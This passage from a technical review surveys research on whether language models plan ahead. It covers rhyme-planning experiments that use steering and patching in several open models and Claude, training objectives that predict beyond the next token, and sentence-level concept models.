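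When they turned the steering off and had the model complete the steered lines, it returned to the original rhyme almost 60 percent of the time. This is consistent with the model looking back at the first line, which still ended in the original word. But steering had often failed to produce the new rhyme, so some of the "steered" lines may already have been leading to the original rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models do little backward planning in couplets, though they found signs of it over shorter distances. In a few of the 14-billion-weight model's circuits, a feature for an ending was active before the model wrote the words leading to it. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they boosted such features in children's stories, the models often wrote the word, and the larger ones sometimes wrote a suitable phrase around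 it, such as "had a recurring dream". The results depended heavily on how strongly they boosted the feature.

A model that looks back can still plan in this limited way. It might write "The owl began to call", look back at a line ending in "light", choose "night" as the rhyme, and only then add "in the" to lead up to it.

### Completing a line without the poem

Maar and colleagues also studied rhyme in their 23 open Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They used ten rhyme families (groups of words such as "king", "ring" and "sing"), with 105 first lines for each. They steered the models from one rhyme family to another at a single token, using the same method as in their experiments on "a" and "an".

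Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the correct rhyme without steering. The exceptions were the base versions of two small models, which rhymed poorly even without steering. In Gemma 2 9B, steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. After a first line ending in "wing", the model produced "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

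The researchers used their regeneration test to check whether the earlier words in such lines set up the ending. In this test, the model supplies the last word without seeing the first line. All 23 models produced the target rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme about as much as ordinary lines favoured the original one.

A shared topic probably doesn't explain the result for steered lines, since a first line about a bird's wing gives no particular reason to end the next line on "light". The words before the rhyme had evidently changed to fit it.

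The test does not show how early in the line the models adapted their words to the rhyme. "Bathed in a golden" makes "light" an easy guess even for someone who has never seen the poem, but a model could have chosen those words by using the first line's rhyme only once it was halfway through the second. A model could also pass the test by choosing only the adjective before the last word to suit the rhyme.

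Maar and colleagues also traced how the rhyme reached the second line in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. They looked at points where steering changed the next word. In one couplet, the first line ended in "brick" and the second began "And stood for years, enduring". The model preferred to continue with "every trick", but when steered towards "-ain" it preferred "sun and rain". The researchers measured this preference by subtracting the score of the original continuation's first token from that of the steered continuation's first token. The difference was −2.60 without steering and 5.48 with it.

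They then left the model unsteered but gave two of its attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, the outputs these heads had produced under steering. The difference rose to 4.61, so the two heads accounted for most of the effect:

(4.61 − (−2.60)) / (5.48 − (−2.60)) = 0.89

In the four couplets they analysed this way, the heads recovered between 59 and 93 percent of the effect.

Throughout the second line, both heads attended to the last word of the first line and to the newline. But they had a large effect on the choice of the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end of the line. This resembles the look-back circuit in Qwen-3, except that the heads in Gemma keep attending to the rhyme even when they have little effect on the next word.

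### From the rhyme word to the newline

The planning site in Claude 3.5 Haiku was the newline after the first line. Ma and Rui looked for a planning site at the same position in 14 open models with up to 70 billion weights. They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word each model would write, and tested them on 200 more. In larger models, the probes predicted the rhyme more accurately from the newline than from the first token of the second line. The largest accuracy gap at any layer grew from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in the largest. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to eight billion weights, the gap could have been due to chance.

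They then tested whether the models used this information. For example, they ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and replaced one of its hidden states with the matching state from a run in which the line ended in "fear". The prompt included the first three words of the second line, "and hoped that". If the patch worked, the model would continue with something like "someone would appear".

The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared when the researchers replaced the states at one token in every layer:

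| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the newline. The others took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

Replacing one layer at a time showed when the change happened in Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers. In the early layers, the patch worked at the last word. Around layer 30 it stopped working there and began to work at the newline, where it peaked at 63 percent at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff, because information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the newline, and later computation uses it from there. A steering experiment with many more prompts showed the same handoff in this model but none in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

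Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the newline. The researchers ran the model with only the last word's hidden state replaced and recorded each head's output at the newline. They then inserted these outputs at the newline in a second, otherwise unchanged run. With the outputs of all five heads inserted, the model produced the new rhyme 57 percent of the time, about 90 percent of the peak effect of replacing the whole state. Randomly chosen sets of heads had no effect.

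The exact percentages are uncertain because the patching experiments used only five pairs of prompts. At the best layer, success on individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 percent. The researchers scored only the final rhyme, so their results don't show whether the words before it changed to suit it.

Maar and colleagues found a similar difference between models. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, a model that Ma and Rui did not test. In another experiment on Gemma 3 27B, they prevented the second line from attending to the newline, to the last word of the first line, or to both. The model failed only when they blocked both. With just one blocked, it still rhymed and prepared for its rhymes well, so after the handoff it can use either position as a source for the rhyme.

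*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) appeared to replicate the Claude result in two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, but the effect it found was at a different token. "Prolepsis" is Jacopin's name for an early decision that later layers do not correct. In one prompt, the third line of a poem ended in "about", and the fourth read "And found a hidden passage", with the last word missing. Jacopin suppressed features for words like "out" and added a feature for "around" at each token in turn. Intervening at the last token of the prompt raised the probability of "around" to 0.457, while intervening at any other token left it near 0.00000005.

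The paper originally called this token the planning site, as in Claude. A correction in July 2026 pointed out that Claude's site was the newline, and reported that further experiments had found no causal effect at the newline in these two models. The rhyme comes immediately after the last token of the prompt, so the model has no words in between in which to prepare for it. Raising the probability of "around" at that token shows that the feature can affect the next word, but it is not evidence of planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition or by Maar and colleagues' definition.

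Jacopin also reported that six other methods, including steering with average differences and activation patching, failed to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B. The corrected paper no longer concludes that researchers need transcoders to detect planning. The position of the intervention may explain some of the failures, since Jacopin steered and patched at the end of the prompt, while Maar and colleagues succeeded by steering at the end of the previous line.

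### Why the results differ

The studies changed different tokens, and only some of them tested whether the words before the rhyme prepared for it:

| Study | Models | Where the researchers intervened | Test of the words before the rhyme | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Newline | Examples of rewritten lines | Some lines changed to suit the new word |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion weights | End of the first line | Completing normal and steered lines under steering | No clear difference |
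| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion weights | Last word or newline | Regeneration without the first line | Above chance in every model |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, up to 70 billion weights | Last word and newline | None | Newline used only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | Each token of the prompt | None in the main experiment | Effect only just before the rhyme |

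Most of these results fit together if open models usually retrieve the rhyme partway through the line and then prepare the last few words, while Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a word before the line begins. The results differ partly because the experiments intervene at different positions. Changing the last word of the first line can change the rhyme whether the model chooses it before the second line or retrieves it partway through. Changing the activations at the newline is more informative because the original rhyme word is still available, so if the rhyme changes anyway, the model must be using information at the newline.

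Even then, the newline may hold only the rhyme sound. Ma and Rui showed that Gemma-3-27B moves information about the rhyme there, which could just give the model a more convenient position to attend to. The evidence from Claude is much closer to choosing an ending in advance. There, the newline had features for particular words that were not in the prompt, and suppressing one of them changed the middle of the next line.

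The disagreement over backward planning is harder to explain by the choice of models, because both Hanna and Ameisen and Maar and colleagues tested Qwen3. But their tests measure different things. The regeneration test removes the first line, so any preference for the intended rhyme must come from the remaining words, and a small preference is enough to beat chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and steered the model while it completed the second. Suppose their steering was strong enough to force the new rhyme in 40 percent of couplets, regardless of the line's wording, and had no effect in the rest. Both kinds of line would then end in the new rhyme 40 percent of the time, even if the wording of the steered lines had led up to it.

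The regeneration test is better at detecting small amounts of preparation, and its positive result is convincing. But a line can pass the test with only a word or two of preparation, so Hanna and Ameisen could still be right that these models seldom plan a whole line.

Researchers could directly test whether a model writes the whole second line towards a chosen rhyme or looks up the rhyme only near the end. They could block attention to the first line while the model writes the first half of the second, then restore it. If the model normally looks up the rhyme only near the end, it should rhyme and prepare its last few words as well as before. If it normally writes the whole line towards a chosen word, the first half should become less suited to the ending. The experiments on Gemma 3 27B blocked attention for the entire line, so they cannot separate these cases.

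The ability to plan for a particular word may also depend on the model. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two Gemma models at the newline towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme with each other. This changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in the 9-billion-weight model and 50 in the 27-billion-weight model. Steering between rhyme families worked better in both. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge with size, which would help explain the stronger results in Claude. But size alone does not explain where a model stores the rhyme, since Llama-3.1-70B barely used the newline.

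These abilities do not depend on instruction tuning. The base models that Maar and colleagues tested also passed the regeneration test, and steering at the newline worked in both the base and tuned versions of the two Gemma models. Tuned models generally rhymed more reliably and did better on the planning measures. Next-token training can therefore teach a model to prepare for a rhyme at least a few words ahead, and later training appears to strengthen this ability. The evidence that a model chooses a specific word before the line begins comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chatbot that had also been through later training, so it is unclear how much of that ability came from next-token training.

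## Training objectives that look beyond the next token

Next-token training can teach a model to prepare a rhyme a few words ahead, but it can also fail to teach which branch to take at the fork of a small star graph. Several groups have tried to fix such failures by adding a training signal about later text. Their models still generate one token at a time, and most of the methods discard the added parts after training.

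### Predicting several tokens from one position

The most direct signal is the later tokens themselves. In 2024, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, put several output heads on one transformer. All the heads start from the same hidden state at position t, and head i predicts the token i places ahead. With n heads, the loss at position t is

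Lₜ = −Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ log pᵢ(xₜ₊ᵢ | x₁, …, xₜ)

The first term is the ordinary next-token loss, which trains a hidden state to carry information about later tokens only through later positions that attend to it. The other terms also train it to do so directly. Teacher forcing helps the extra heads less. On a star graph, for example, they have to predict later nodes without seeing the ones in between.

Because the heads predict separately, their tokens may come from different continuations. Suppose "She flew to" is followed by "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. The first head gives "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each, and the second does the same for "York" and "Angeles". Together they would give "New Angeles" a probability of 1/4. Their lowest possible combined loss is 2 bits, although the choice of city carries only 1 bit of information.

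*LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek-V3 as the first large frontier model to use multi-token prediction in pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 avoids this problem by giving the true next token to the module that predicts the token after it, so the module can predict "York" after "New". The model was trained to predict only one token beyond the next.

In the 2024 experiments, a model with 13 billion weights solved 12 percent more problems than a comparable next-token model on HumanEval and 17 percent more on MBPP, both of which are sets of short Python tasks. The benefit grew with model size, and the method made models with fewer than about three billion weights worse.

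The extra heads can also speed up text generation. In a technique called speculative decoding, the model drafts several tokens at once, checks them all in a single pass and keeps the ones before the first mistake. Gloeckle and colleagues' four-token models ran up to three times as fast. This gain requires only that some later tokens be easy to guess. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) adds multi-token drafting to a trained model without changing its next-token output. According to *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026), applying the next-token loss at early layers as well as the last one gives the middle layers more information about later tokens.

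If a model drops the extra heads before use, they can help it only by improving its training. The evidence that they do so is weak for small models. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. Multi-token prediction made the models 1.4 to 1.75 times as fast but did not raise their average score on eight language benchmarks.

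### Predicting the next hidden state

Exact tokens are a noisy target, since the loss treats a paraphrase as a mistake. Teoh and colleagues instead train a model to make its own hidden states predictable. Beside the transformer they put a small network f, which receives the last-layer hidden state hₜ and the true next token xₜ₊₁ and estimates the next hidden state:

ĥₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

To look further ahead, f runs again on its own estimate and the next true token. With a horizon of d steps, the full loss is

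L = L_next-token + λ₁ L_state + λ₂ L_KL

L_state = averageₜ (1/d) Σᵢ₌₁ᵈ SmoothL1(sg[hₜ₊ᵢ], ĥₜ₊ᵢ)

L_KL = averageₜ (1/d) Σᵢ₌₁ᵈ KL(p(· | sg[hₜ₊ᵢ]) ‖ p(· | ĥₜ₊ᵢ))

SmoothL1 is a distance that grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones. The KL term measures how far the token probabilities computed from the estimated state differ from those computed from the real state. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms, and sg stands for "stop gradient", which is explained below.

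The new terms train the last layer's output to help with later predictions, which ordinary training does not do. In the mystery story with the key in the teapot, an ordinary transformer can store the location at the word "teapot" and attend back to it when needed. But f cannot attend to anything, so to estimate the state that predicts "teapot", it needs a previous state that already contains the location. Each state before that must contain it too, back through the paragraph about the weather.

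Teoh and colleagues prove that if the next-token and state predictions are both perfect, every hidden state is what they call a belief state, meaning it contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the future. The proof needs only a one-step horizon, because one can draw a token from hₜ, compute the next state, draw another token, and so on to the end of the text. Like the argument about predictive states, the proof assumes perfect training and does not require the model to have chosen an ending.

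The stop-gradient marks mean that training treats the target hₜ₊ᵢ as fixed. Without them, training could lower the loss by making the target easier to predict, as well as by improving the prediction. The easiest target is a hidden state that is the same everywhere, which the network f would predict perfectly but which would carry no information. Researchers call this representational collapse.

The next-token loss already works against full collapse, since a constant state cannot predict text, but detaching the targets still helped. When Teoh and colleagues left the state targets attached in a model of children's stories, probes recovered less information about later tokens from the hidden states, even though the latent losses fell slightly. On planning puzzles, they found detaching essential for high accuracy.

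Teoh and colleagues trained several models on taxi routes through Manhattan. Every model, including the ordinary one, chose a legal next turn 100 percent of the time. The researchers then tested the models on new pairs of start and destination, and replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn three times out of four. The ordinary model still produced a valid route in 85 percent of cases, while the next-latent and multi-token prediction models both did so in 95 percent.

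In another test, the models received two different routes to the same junction, with the same destination. The same continuations are possible after either route, so a model should continue both in the same way. The continuations matched 65 percent of the time after ordinary training, 64 percent with multi-token prediction and 71 percent with next-latent prediction.

### Longer jumps and whole answers

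Predicting eight tokens ahead requires running f eight times, mostly on its own estimates, so its errors build up. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (Shi, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adds a coarser level that covers the same distance in fewer steps. An attention layer condenses the last k hidden states into one vector uₜ, and a second network predicts uₜ₊ₖ from uₜ in one step, without using the tokens in between.

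The full loss has five parts. Three are the terms of next-latent prediction, the fourth is a loss on the jump, and the fifth is a next-token loss for an extra head that takes both hₜ and uₜ as input. Only the transformer and its ordinary output head remain after training. In models with a billion weights, errors were about the same as with next-latent prediction at short range, and lower as the range approached eight steps.

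On HumanEval, the hierarchical model solved 11.3 percent of problems, compared with 10.6 percent for next-latent prediction, 9.2 percent for multi-token prediction and 8.8 percent for ordinary training. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the top two differ by about one problem. Shi and colleagues give no figures for repeated training runs.

LightMTP does away with the step-by-step network. A small head g reads the last-layer state at position t and predicts a middle-layer state k positions later:

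loss = 1 − cos(g(hₜ), sg[mₜ₊ₖ])

Here m is the state at layer 16 of 24, and the cosine compares the directions of the two vectors. Since g does not receive the tokens in between, it has to anticipate them, whereas f only has to compute what each new token changes. A second version predicts the states at all k positions. The heads add at most 1 percent to the number of weights.

Czinczoll and colleagues also tried to prevent collapse by adding a penalty when the hidden states within a text all point the same way. This made later tokens easier to read from the hidden states, but perplexity got worse. Storing more information about later tokens in a hidden state therefore does not always make a better language model.

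An earlier method, *Semformer* (Yin, Ding and colleagues, 2024), trained the model to predict a summary of its whole answer. It inserted a few "planning tokens" between the question and the answer. A separate network, an autoencoder, learned to compress the true answer into the same number of short vectors and to rebuild the answer from them. Training pushed the language model's hidden states at the planning tokens towards those vectors.

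This raised GPT-2 Large's accuracy on star graphs with ten arms and a path length of 20 from 10 percent, which is chance, to 99.6 percent. Predicting three tokens at once left the model at chance on those graphs and solved only one of the eight graph shapes tested. Accuracy on the same graphs also fell back to chance when Yin and colleagues encoded the answer with the language model itself instead of the autoencoder.

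Future-summary prediction, a more recent method by Mahajan and colleagues, takes its targets from a second language model that reads text from right to left. A version built by Czinczoll and colleagues did slightly better than ordinary training at predicting the last word of short passages, but its accuracy on number puzzles became unstable in two of three runs.

### What a small latent loss guarantees

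Collapse shows that a model can have hidden states that are easy to predict and useless. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, works out when a low latent loss goes with good token prediction. If zₜ is the hidden state and f the map that predicts the next one from it, the one-step latent loss is

R₁ = average of ‖f(zₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖²

A predictor that uses only the hidden state can reach the lowest possible cross-entropy if and only if the state determines the correct next-token probabilities. A small R₁ doesn't guarantee this, because two pasts with different next-token probabilities can still lead to the same state. For example, if a text alternates between A and B, a constant hidden state gives R₁ = 0, but the best prediction from it assigns each letter a probability of one half. The loss is then 1 bit per token, whereas a good model would have a loss of zero.

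So the guarantee depends mostly on what the state contains, which R₁ does not measure. A small R₁ means that the predicted state is close to the real one. If small changes in the state change the token probabilities only slightly, the two states will give nearly the same predictions. This is why next-latent prediction needs both of its main terms, the next-token loss to keep the states informative and the state loss to make them predictable.

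Over several steps the guarantee weakens. Let Rₖ be the loss after f has run k times on its own output, and L the most by which f can stretch the distance between two states. Then

√Rₖ₊₁ ≤ L√Rₖ + √R₁

The error stays bounded if L is below 1, but the bound grows exponentially if L is above 1. In one of Hong's examples, the state keeps 90 percent of its value at each step and receives fresh noise. After eight steps, the squared error is 4.3 times its one-step value, or eight times if the state keeps all of its value. The error can grow even when token loss is low, because it can grow in a part of the state that the output head does not use.

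R₁ also depends on the scale of the hidden states. Halving every state and doubling the output weights leaves the token probabilities unchanged but cuts R₁ to a quarter. This may explain why, near the end of Teoh and colleagues' pretraining runs, the state loss rose while the small network's predictions of later tokens kept improving. They suspect that the scale or geometry of the states had changed.

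### Hidden steps before a token

The methods so far leave the computation behind each written token as it was. Latent lookahead adds to it. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, illustrate the idea with a 4×4 Sudoku in which the first blank could be 1 or 3. A later blank can only be 3, which forces the first to be 1. With three hidden steps, the model fills the first blank like this:

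1. It reads the puzzle and computes the last-layer hidden state at the final token.
2. The program adds this state to the input, as if it were the embedding of a new token, and runs the model again to get a second state.
3. It adds the second state in the same way and gets a third.
4. In a final pass, the three added positions attend to one another in both directions, so the first can use what the others hold about later blanks.
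5. The model reads its next token, "1", from the first added position.

During training, the loss compares the predictions at the three added positions with the next three true tokens. In use, the model writes only the first of these tokens and can still attend to the added positions as it continues.

Noci and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from scratch. The model took its hidden steps once, before the answer, with as many steps as the answer or its reasoning had tokens: 19 for the small Sudoku, 70 for the full one and 5 for ProsQA, which asks which of two nodes in a graph can be reached from a starting node. As a control, they gave another model the same number of meaningless "pause" tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

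| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| 7×7 maze | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

The maze result is weak, since a gain of three points on 200 mazes is six mazes. The Sudoku gains are large, and extra depth does not explain them. On the small puzzles, the two-layer model with 15 hidden steps scored 89 percent, while an ordinary 32-layer transformer using a similar amount of computation scored 80 percent. Training only the last hidden step worked less well than training all of them.

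Adding the method to pretrained models gave mixed results. The accuracy of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on grade-school mathematics went from 38.0 to 39.0 percent with four hidden steps and to 37.9 percent with six. A small Qwen model did not improve at Sudoku. Noci and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may already have learned some lookahead, though they did not test this. The models may equally have had too little further training to learn a new way of computing.

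### Puzzles and ordinary text

Countdown allows a comparison between methods. In this number game, the model has to combine four given numbers to reach a target. From 90, 8, 20 and 50, for example, it can reach 24 with 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. An early mistake can make the target unreachable. If the model starts with 90 − 8 = 82, no combination of 82, 20 and 50 gives 24.

The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved when the targets did not appear in training. The two studies used different transformers and counted horizons slightly differently, so figures are comparable only within the same study.

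| Study | Method | Ordinary training | Horizon 1 | Horizon 4 | Horizon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | Multi-token prediction | 33.1 | 39.2 | 49.7 | 57.3 |
| Teoh and colleagues | Next-latent prediction | 33.1 | 54.8 | 57.6 | 58.7 |
| Czinczoll and colleagues | Multi-token prediction, linear heads | 46.4 | – | 55.8 | 58.9 |
| Czinczoll and colleagues | LightMTP, single target | 46.4 | 50.6 | 55.5 | 56.7 |

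All the methods help, and LightMTP's gain is 10 points. Predicting hidden states works clearly better than multi-token prediction only at short horizons. By eight steps, multi-token prediction does almost as well in one study and better in the other, though it adds far more weights than LightMTP does.

These objectives barely change scores on general language benchmarks. Teoh and colleagues' best next-latent model averaged 59.2 percent on eight benchmarks, compared with 58.8 percent for ordinary training, but its perplexity on held-out text was worse (10.88 against 10.52). On a suite of 22 datasets, Czinczoll and colleagues' best LightMTP model scored 40.6 and the ordinary model 40.4, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The token-level baselines in that study all did worse than ordinary training.

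Semformer's small pretrained model lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 37.5 to 35.6. Planning tokens with no training target already lowered it to 35.9, so most of the gain came from having the extra tokens. On a test of long-range context, the tokens helped only when they had a training target, with perplexity falling from 42.5 to 38.8.

A separate team, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), also tested next-latent prediction in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, using models trained on only 10 million words. The method improved results on five of seven language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning and made the models' predictions match human reading behaviour more closely. A change to the attention mechanism mattered more for grammar than next-latent prediction did.

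Results on code fall somewhere in between. After fine-tuning, one version of LightMTP solved 16.4 percent of MBPP problems within five attempts, compared with 11.4 percent for ordinary training. Its failed programs also contained fewer undefined names and syntax errors. Czinczoll and colleagues interpret this as better local consistency, which does not necessarily mean a better understanding of the task.

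The flat results on general benchmarks are weaker evidence against these methods than they look, because many of those benchmarks only require a model to choose between given answers or supply one word, which takes little planning. None of these studies tested whether a model writes better rhymes or sets up the end of a story, where an effect on planning should be clearest.

### Planning inside the trained models

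Higher scores in Countdown could come from better planning or better arithmetic, so Czinczoll and colleagues checked whether the target was still reachable after each equation. From the first equation on, models trained with LightMTP or multi-token prediction kept it reachable more often than the ordinary model did. This is good evidence that the early steps these models write suit what has to come later, but a model could make such choices by learning which first steps tend to work, without representing the later equations.

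Most of the evidence from hidden states is of the weaker kind. Teoh and colleagues trained probes to predict tokens up to 20 places ahead from the hidden states of models trained on children's stories. The probes predicted better from models trained with next-latent prediction than from ordinary models. The researchers did not examine how the states were organised or change them to see whether the story changed. In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' path-finding experiments, multi-token training made the unused correct route stand out more on long paths and less on short ones.

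Yin and colleagues examined attention in Semformer and found that the planning tokens attended to the nodes on the correct path, and the answer tokens attended to the planning tokens. Neither pattern appeared with untrained planning tokens. These results are consistent with the model storing a plan and then using it, although attention weights alone do not show what information passed between the tokens.

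Latent lookahead comes closest to a causal test. As the model took more hidden steps on a small Sudoku, its prediction for the first blank moved towards the right number. When Noci and colleagues trained a version in which the positions added by the method could not attend to later ones, accuracy fell, so information about later blanks was helping the model fill the first. This resembles backward planning, but it happens at the added positions. It does not show that a training signal about the future makes an ordinary transformer plan more at the tokens it reads and writes.

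## Models that predict sentences or concepts

Multi-token and next-latent prediction add training signals to models that still generate text one token at a time. Another approach predicts larger units. A model that predicts the meaning of the next sentence before putting it into words has a plan for that sentence by design.

### Predicting the next sentence

At Meta, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024), in *Large Concept Models*, built models that predict sentences in the vector space of SONAR, the system that the ParaScopes study used to decode paragraphs from hidden states. The models work as follows:

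1. A program splits the text into sentences and cuts very long ones into shorter pieces.
2. SONAR's encoder turns each sentence into a vector.
3. A transformer reads the vectors so far and predicts the vector of the next sentence.
4. SONAR's decoder turns the predicted vector into words.

The transformer then takes its own prediction as input and predicts another sentence. It stops when a prediction comes close to the vector for "End of text.", a sentence that the researchers added to every training document.

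The researchers call each sentence vector a concept. SONAR was trained largely on translation and covers 200 languages, so a sentence and its translation should have similar vectors. A prediction with the right meaning therefore gets a low loss even if its wording differs from the original.

The plan covers only one sentence. The model still generates sentences autoregressively, and during training it still receives the true earlier sentences. Sentences averaged about 19 tokens in the largest training set, so a clue and its explanation are fewer steps apart than in a token model. But the model can still write the clue without having chosen the explanation.

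### The average of two good answers

The simplest version of the model minimises the squared distance between the predicted vector and the true one. This goes wrong when a text could continue in more than one way. Suppose that the next sentence is equally likely to accept a dinner invitation or to decline it, and that the two sentences have the vectors a = (4, 3) and b = (−4, 3). The expected loss of a prediction p is

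½‖p − a‖² + ½‖p − b‖² = ‖p − (a + b)/2‖² + ¼‖a − b‖²

Predicting either sentence gives an expected loss of 32, because the squared error is 0 half the time and 64 otherwise. Predicting the midpoint, (0, 3), gives 16. The prediction with the lowest loss is therefore a vector that represents neither accepting nor declining, and it may not correspond to any sentence. A next-token model avoids this problem because it can give "Unfortunately" a probability of one half and then sample either that word or another.

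Barrault and colleagues tried two remedies. The first is diffusion, a method best known from image generators. During training, the researchers add random noise ε to the true next vector x:

noisy vector = αx + σε

The model learns to recover x from the noisy vector and the earlier sentences. The loss is still a squared error, so the best guess from pure noise is still the midpoint. But in use, the program moves the vector only part of the way towards each guess before running the model again. If the vector drifts towards (4, 3), acceptance becomes the more likely answer, and the next guess moves further in that direction. After 40 steps the vector should be close to one of the two sentences. The One-Tower diffusion version uses a single transformer to read the earlier sentences and remove the noise, while the Two-Tower version uses a separate transformer for each task.

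The second remedy, quantisation, replaces each sentence vector with a sum of 64 entries from fixed lists of 8,192 vectors each. The first entry gives a rough approximation and the later ones refine it. One quantised version assigns probabilities to the entries, as a next-token model does to tokens. The other is trained with a squared-error loss to predict the remaining part of the vector, then picks a nearby entry.

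The table compares versions with about 1.6 billion weights. The first three measures come from ordinary web text. "Fit" is how much the ten preceding sentences improved GPT-2's prediction of the new sentence, in log-probability per token. The researchers measured coherence, from 0 to 1, after further training on stories.

| Version | Distance to true next sentence | Distance after decoding and re-encoding | Fit | Story coherence |
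|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.204 | 0.261 | −0.105 | 0.482 |
| Diffusion, One-Tower | 0.279 | 0.273 | 1.110 | 0.968 |
| Diffusion, Two-Tower | 0.265 | 0.261 | 1.134 | 0.938 |
| Quantised, squared error | 0.279 | 0.283 | 0.715 | 0.847 |
| Quantised, probabilities | 0.270 | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.704 |
| Ordinary Llama-style model | – | – | – | 0.984 |

The squared-error model's predictions were the closest to the true vectors, but their advantage over Two-Tower's disappeared once SONAR had turned them into words and back into vectors. This would happen if many of the predictions lay between the vectors of real sentences. The squared-error model's sentences also had almost no connection with the text before them.

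Diffusion largely fixed the problem, although its high fit may come partly from repetition. The diffusion models' sentences were more than twice as similar to something earlier in the text as the true next sentences were. Quantisation helped less, perhaps because SONAR was not designed for it. Vectors rebuilt from the 64 entries reached only about 70 percent of SONAR's usual score for recovering the original words. The ordinary model, which had slightly fewer weights and the same training data, still wrote the most coherent stories.

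### Larger models and later versions

Barrault and colleagues then trained a Two-Tower model with seven billion weights on 2.7 trillion tokens of text. Its news summaries matched human-written ones about as well as those from ordinary models of similar size, or better. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words a summary shares with the human one, and on one dataset the Two-Tower model scored 23.7, compared with 20.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. But an automatic judge rated its sentences much less fluent, at 0.68 against 0.94. The researchers suggest that such judges may favour text from ordinary language models, but that cannot explain this result, because the human summaries scored 0.99.

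The model did worse when it had to expand a summary into a full article, a task that requires more planning. On one set of news stories, its fluency score fell to 0.47, while the three ordinary models scored between 0.84 and 0.96.

Its best results were in languages other than English. The transformer was trained only on English, yet it slightly outscored Llama on average over the six languages that both models officially support, and it could summarise text in many others. This is good evidence that a model can work on the content of sentences independently of their language, though SONAR had already learned to match sentences across languages.

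The researchers also tried planning beyond the sentence by training a model to mark the end of each paragraph and then predict a vector describing what the next one should be about. Average coherence rose from 2.74 to 2.82 out of 5, a statistically significant but small gain. However, the same Llama model wrote the descriptions used in training and judged the results.

Later work has used SONAR's vectors in different ways. *SONAR-LLM* describes models of up to 1.3 billion weights that predict sentence vectors but replace diffusion with a loss based on the likelihood of the text. Qiu et al., in *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment*, kept the diffusion objective and added images and video. Their model matched leading vision-language models on captioning and question answering, and beat them in 61 of 62 languages. As with Meta's model, the clearest advantage is in working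 across languages.

### The costs of sentence vectors

A sentence is a convenient unit but often a poor match for an idea. "The bridge is unsafe, so the council has closed it and buses will use the tunnel" contains at least three claims, and a model has to predict them all in one vector. Splitting the sentence can make matters worse, since a fragment such as "has closed it and buses" may be harder to encode than the whole. Almost every sentence in a large text collection is also unique, so the model rarely trains on the same target twice.

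The model also inherits the weaknesses of its encoder. Barrault and colleagues added noise to the vectors of 50 million pieces of text and checked whether SONAR's decoder could still recover the text. The noise affected long sentences more than short ones, and the most fragile vectors mostly came from links, references, identification codes and numbers. A small error in predicting a sentence about a bridge might change "1987" to "1978" without changing the rest of the meaning.

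Another drawback is that these models don't give exact probabilities. Softmax can assign a probability to each of 100,000 tokens, but there is no list of all possible sentences. Barrault and colleagues therefore could not compute perplexity and had to use measures like those in the table. They also note that training with softmax makes a model favour the right token over the alternatives, which matters for code, mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

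*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes a method that also gives up exact probabilities to write text in fewer steps. It compresses each group of K tokens into one vector and trains a model to predict the next vector, so a text of T tokens needs only T/K predictions. *Physical Transformer* (2026), which builds on the method, gives four tokens as a typical group and reports that the decoder recovers the tokens with over 99.9 percent accuracy. Because each vector has to preserve the exact wording, two paraphrases must have different vectors, so the method does little to separate an idea from its wording.

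### A planner for an ordinary language model

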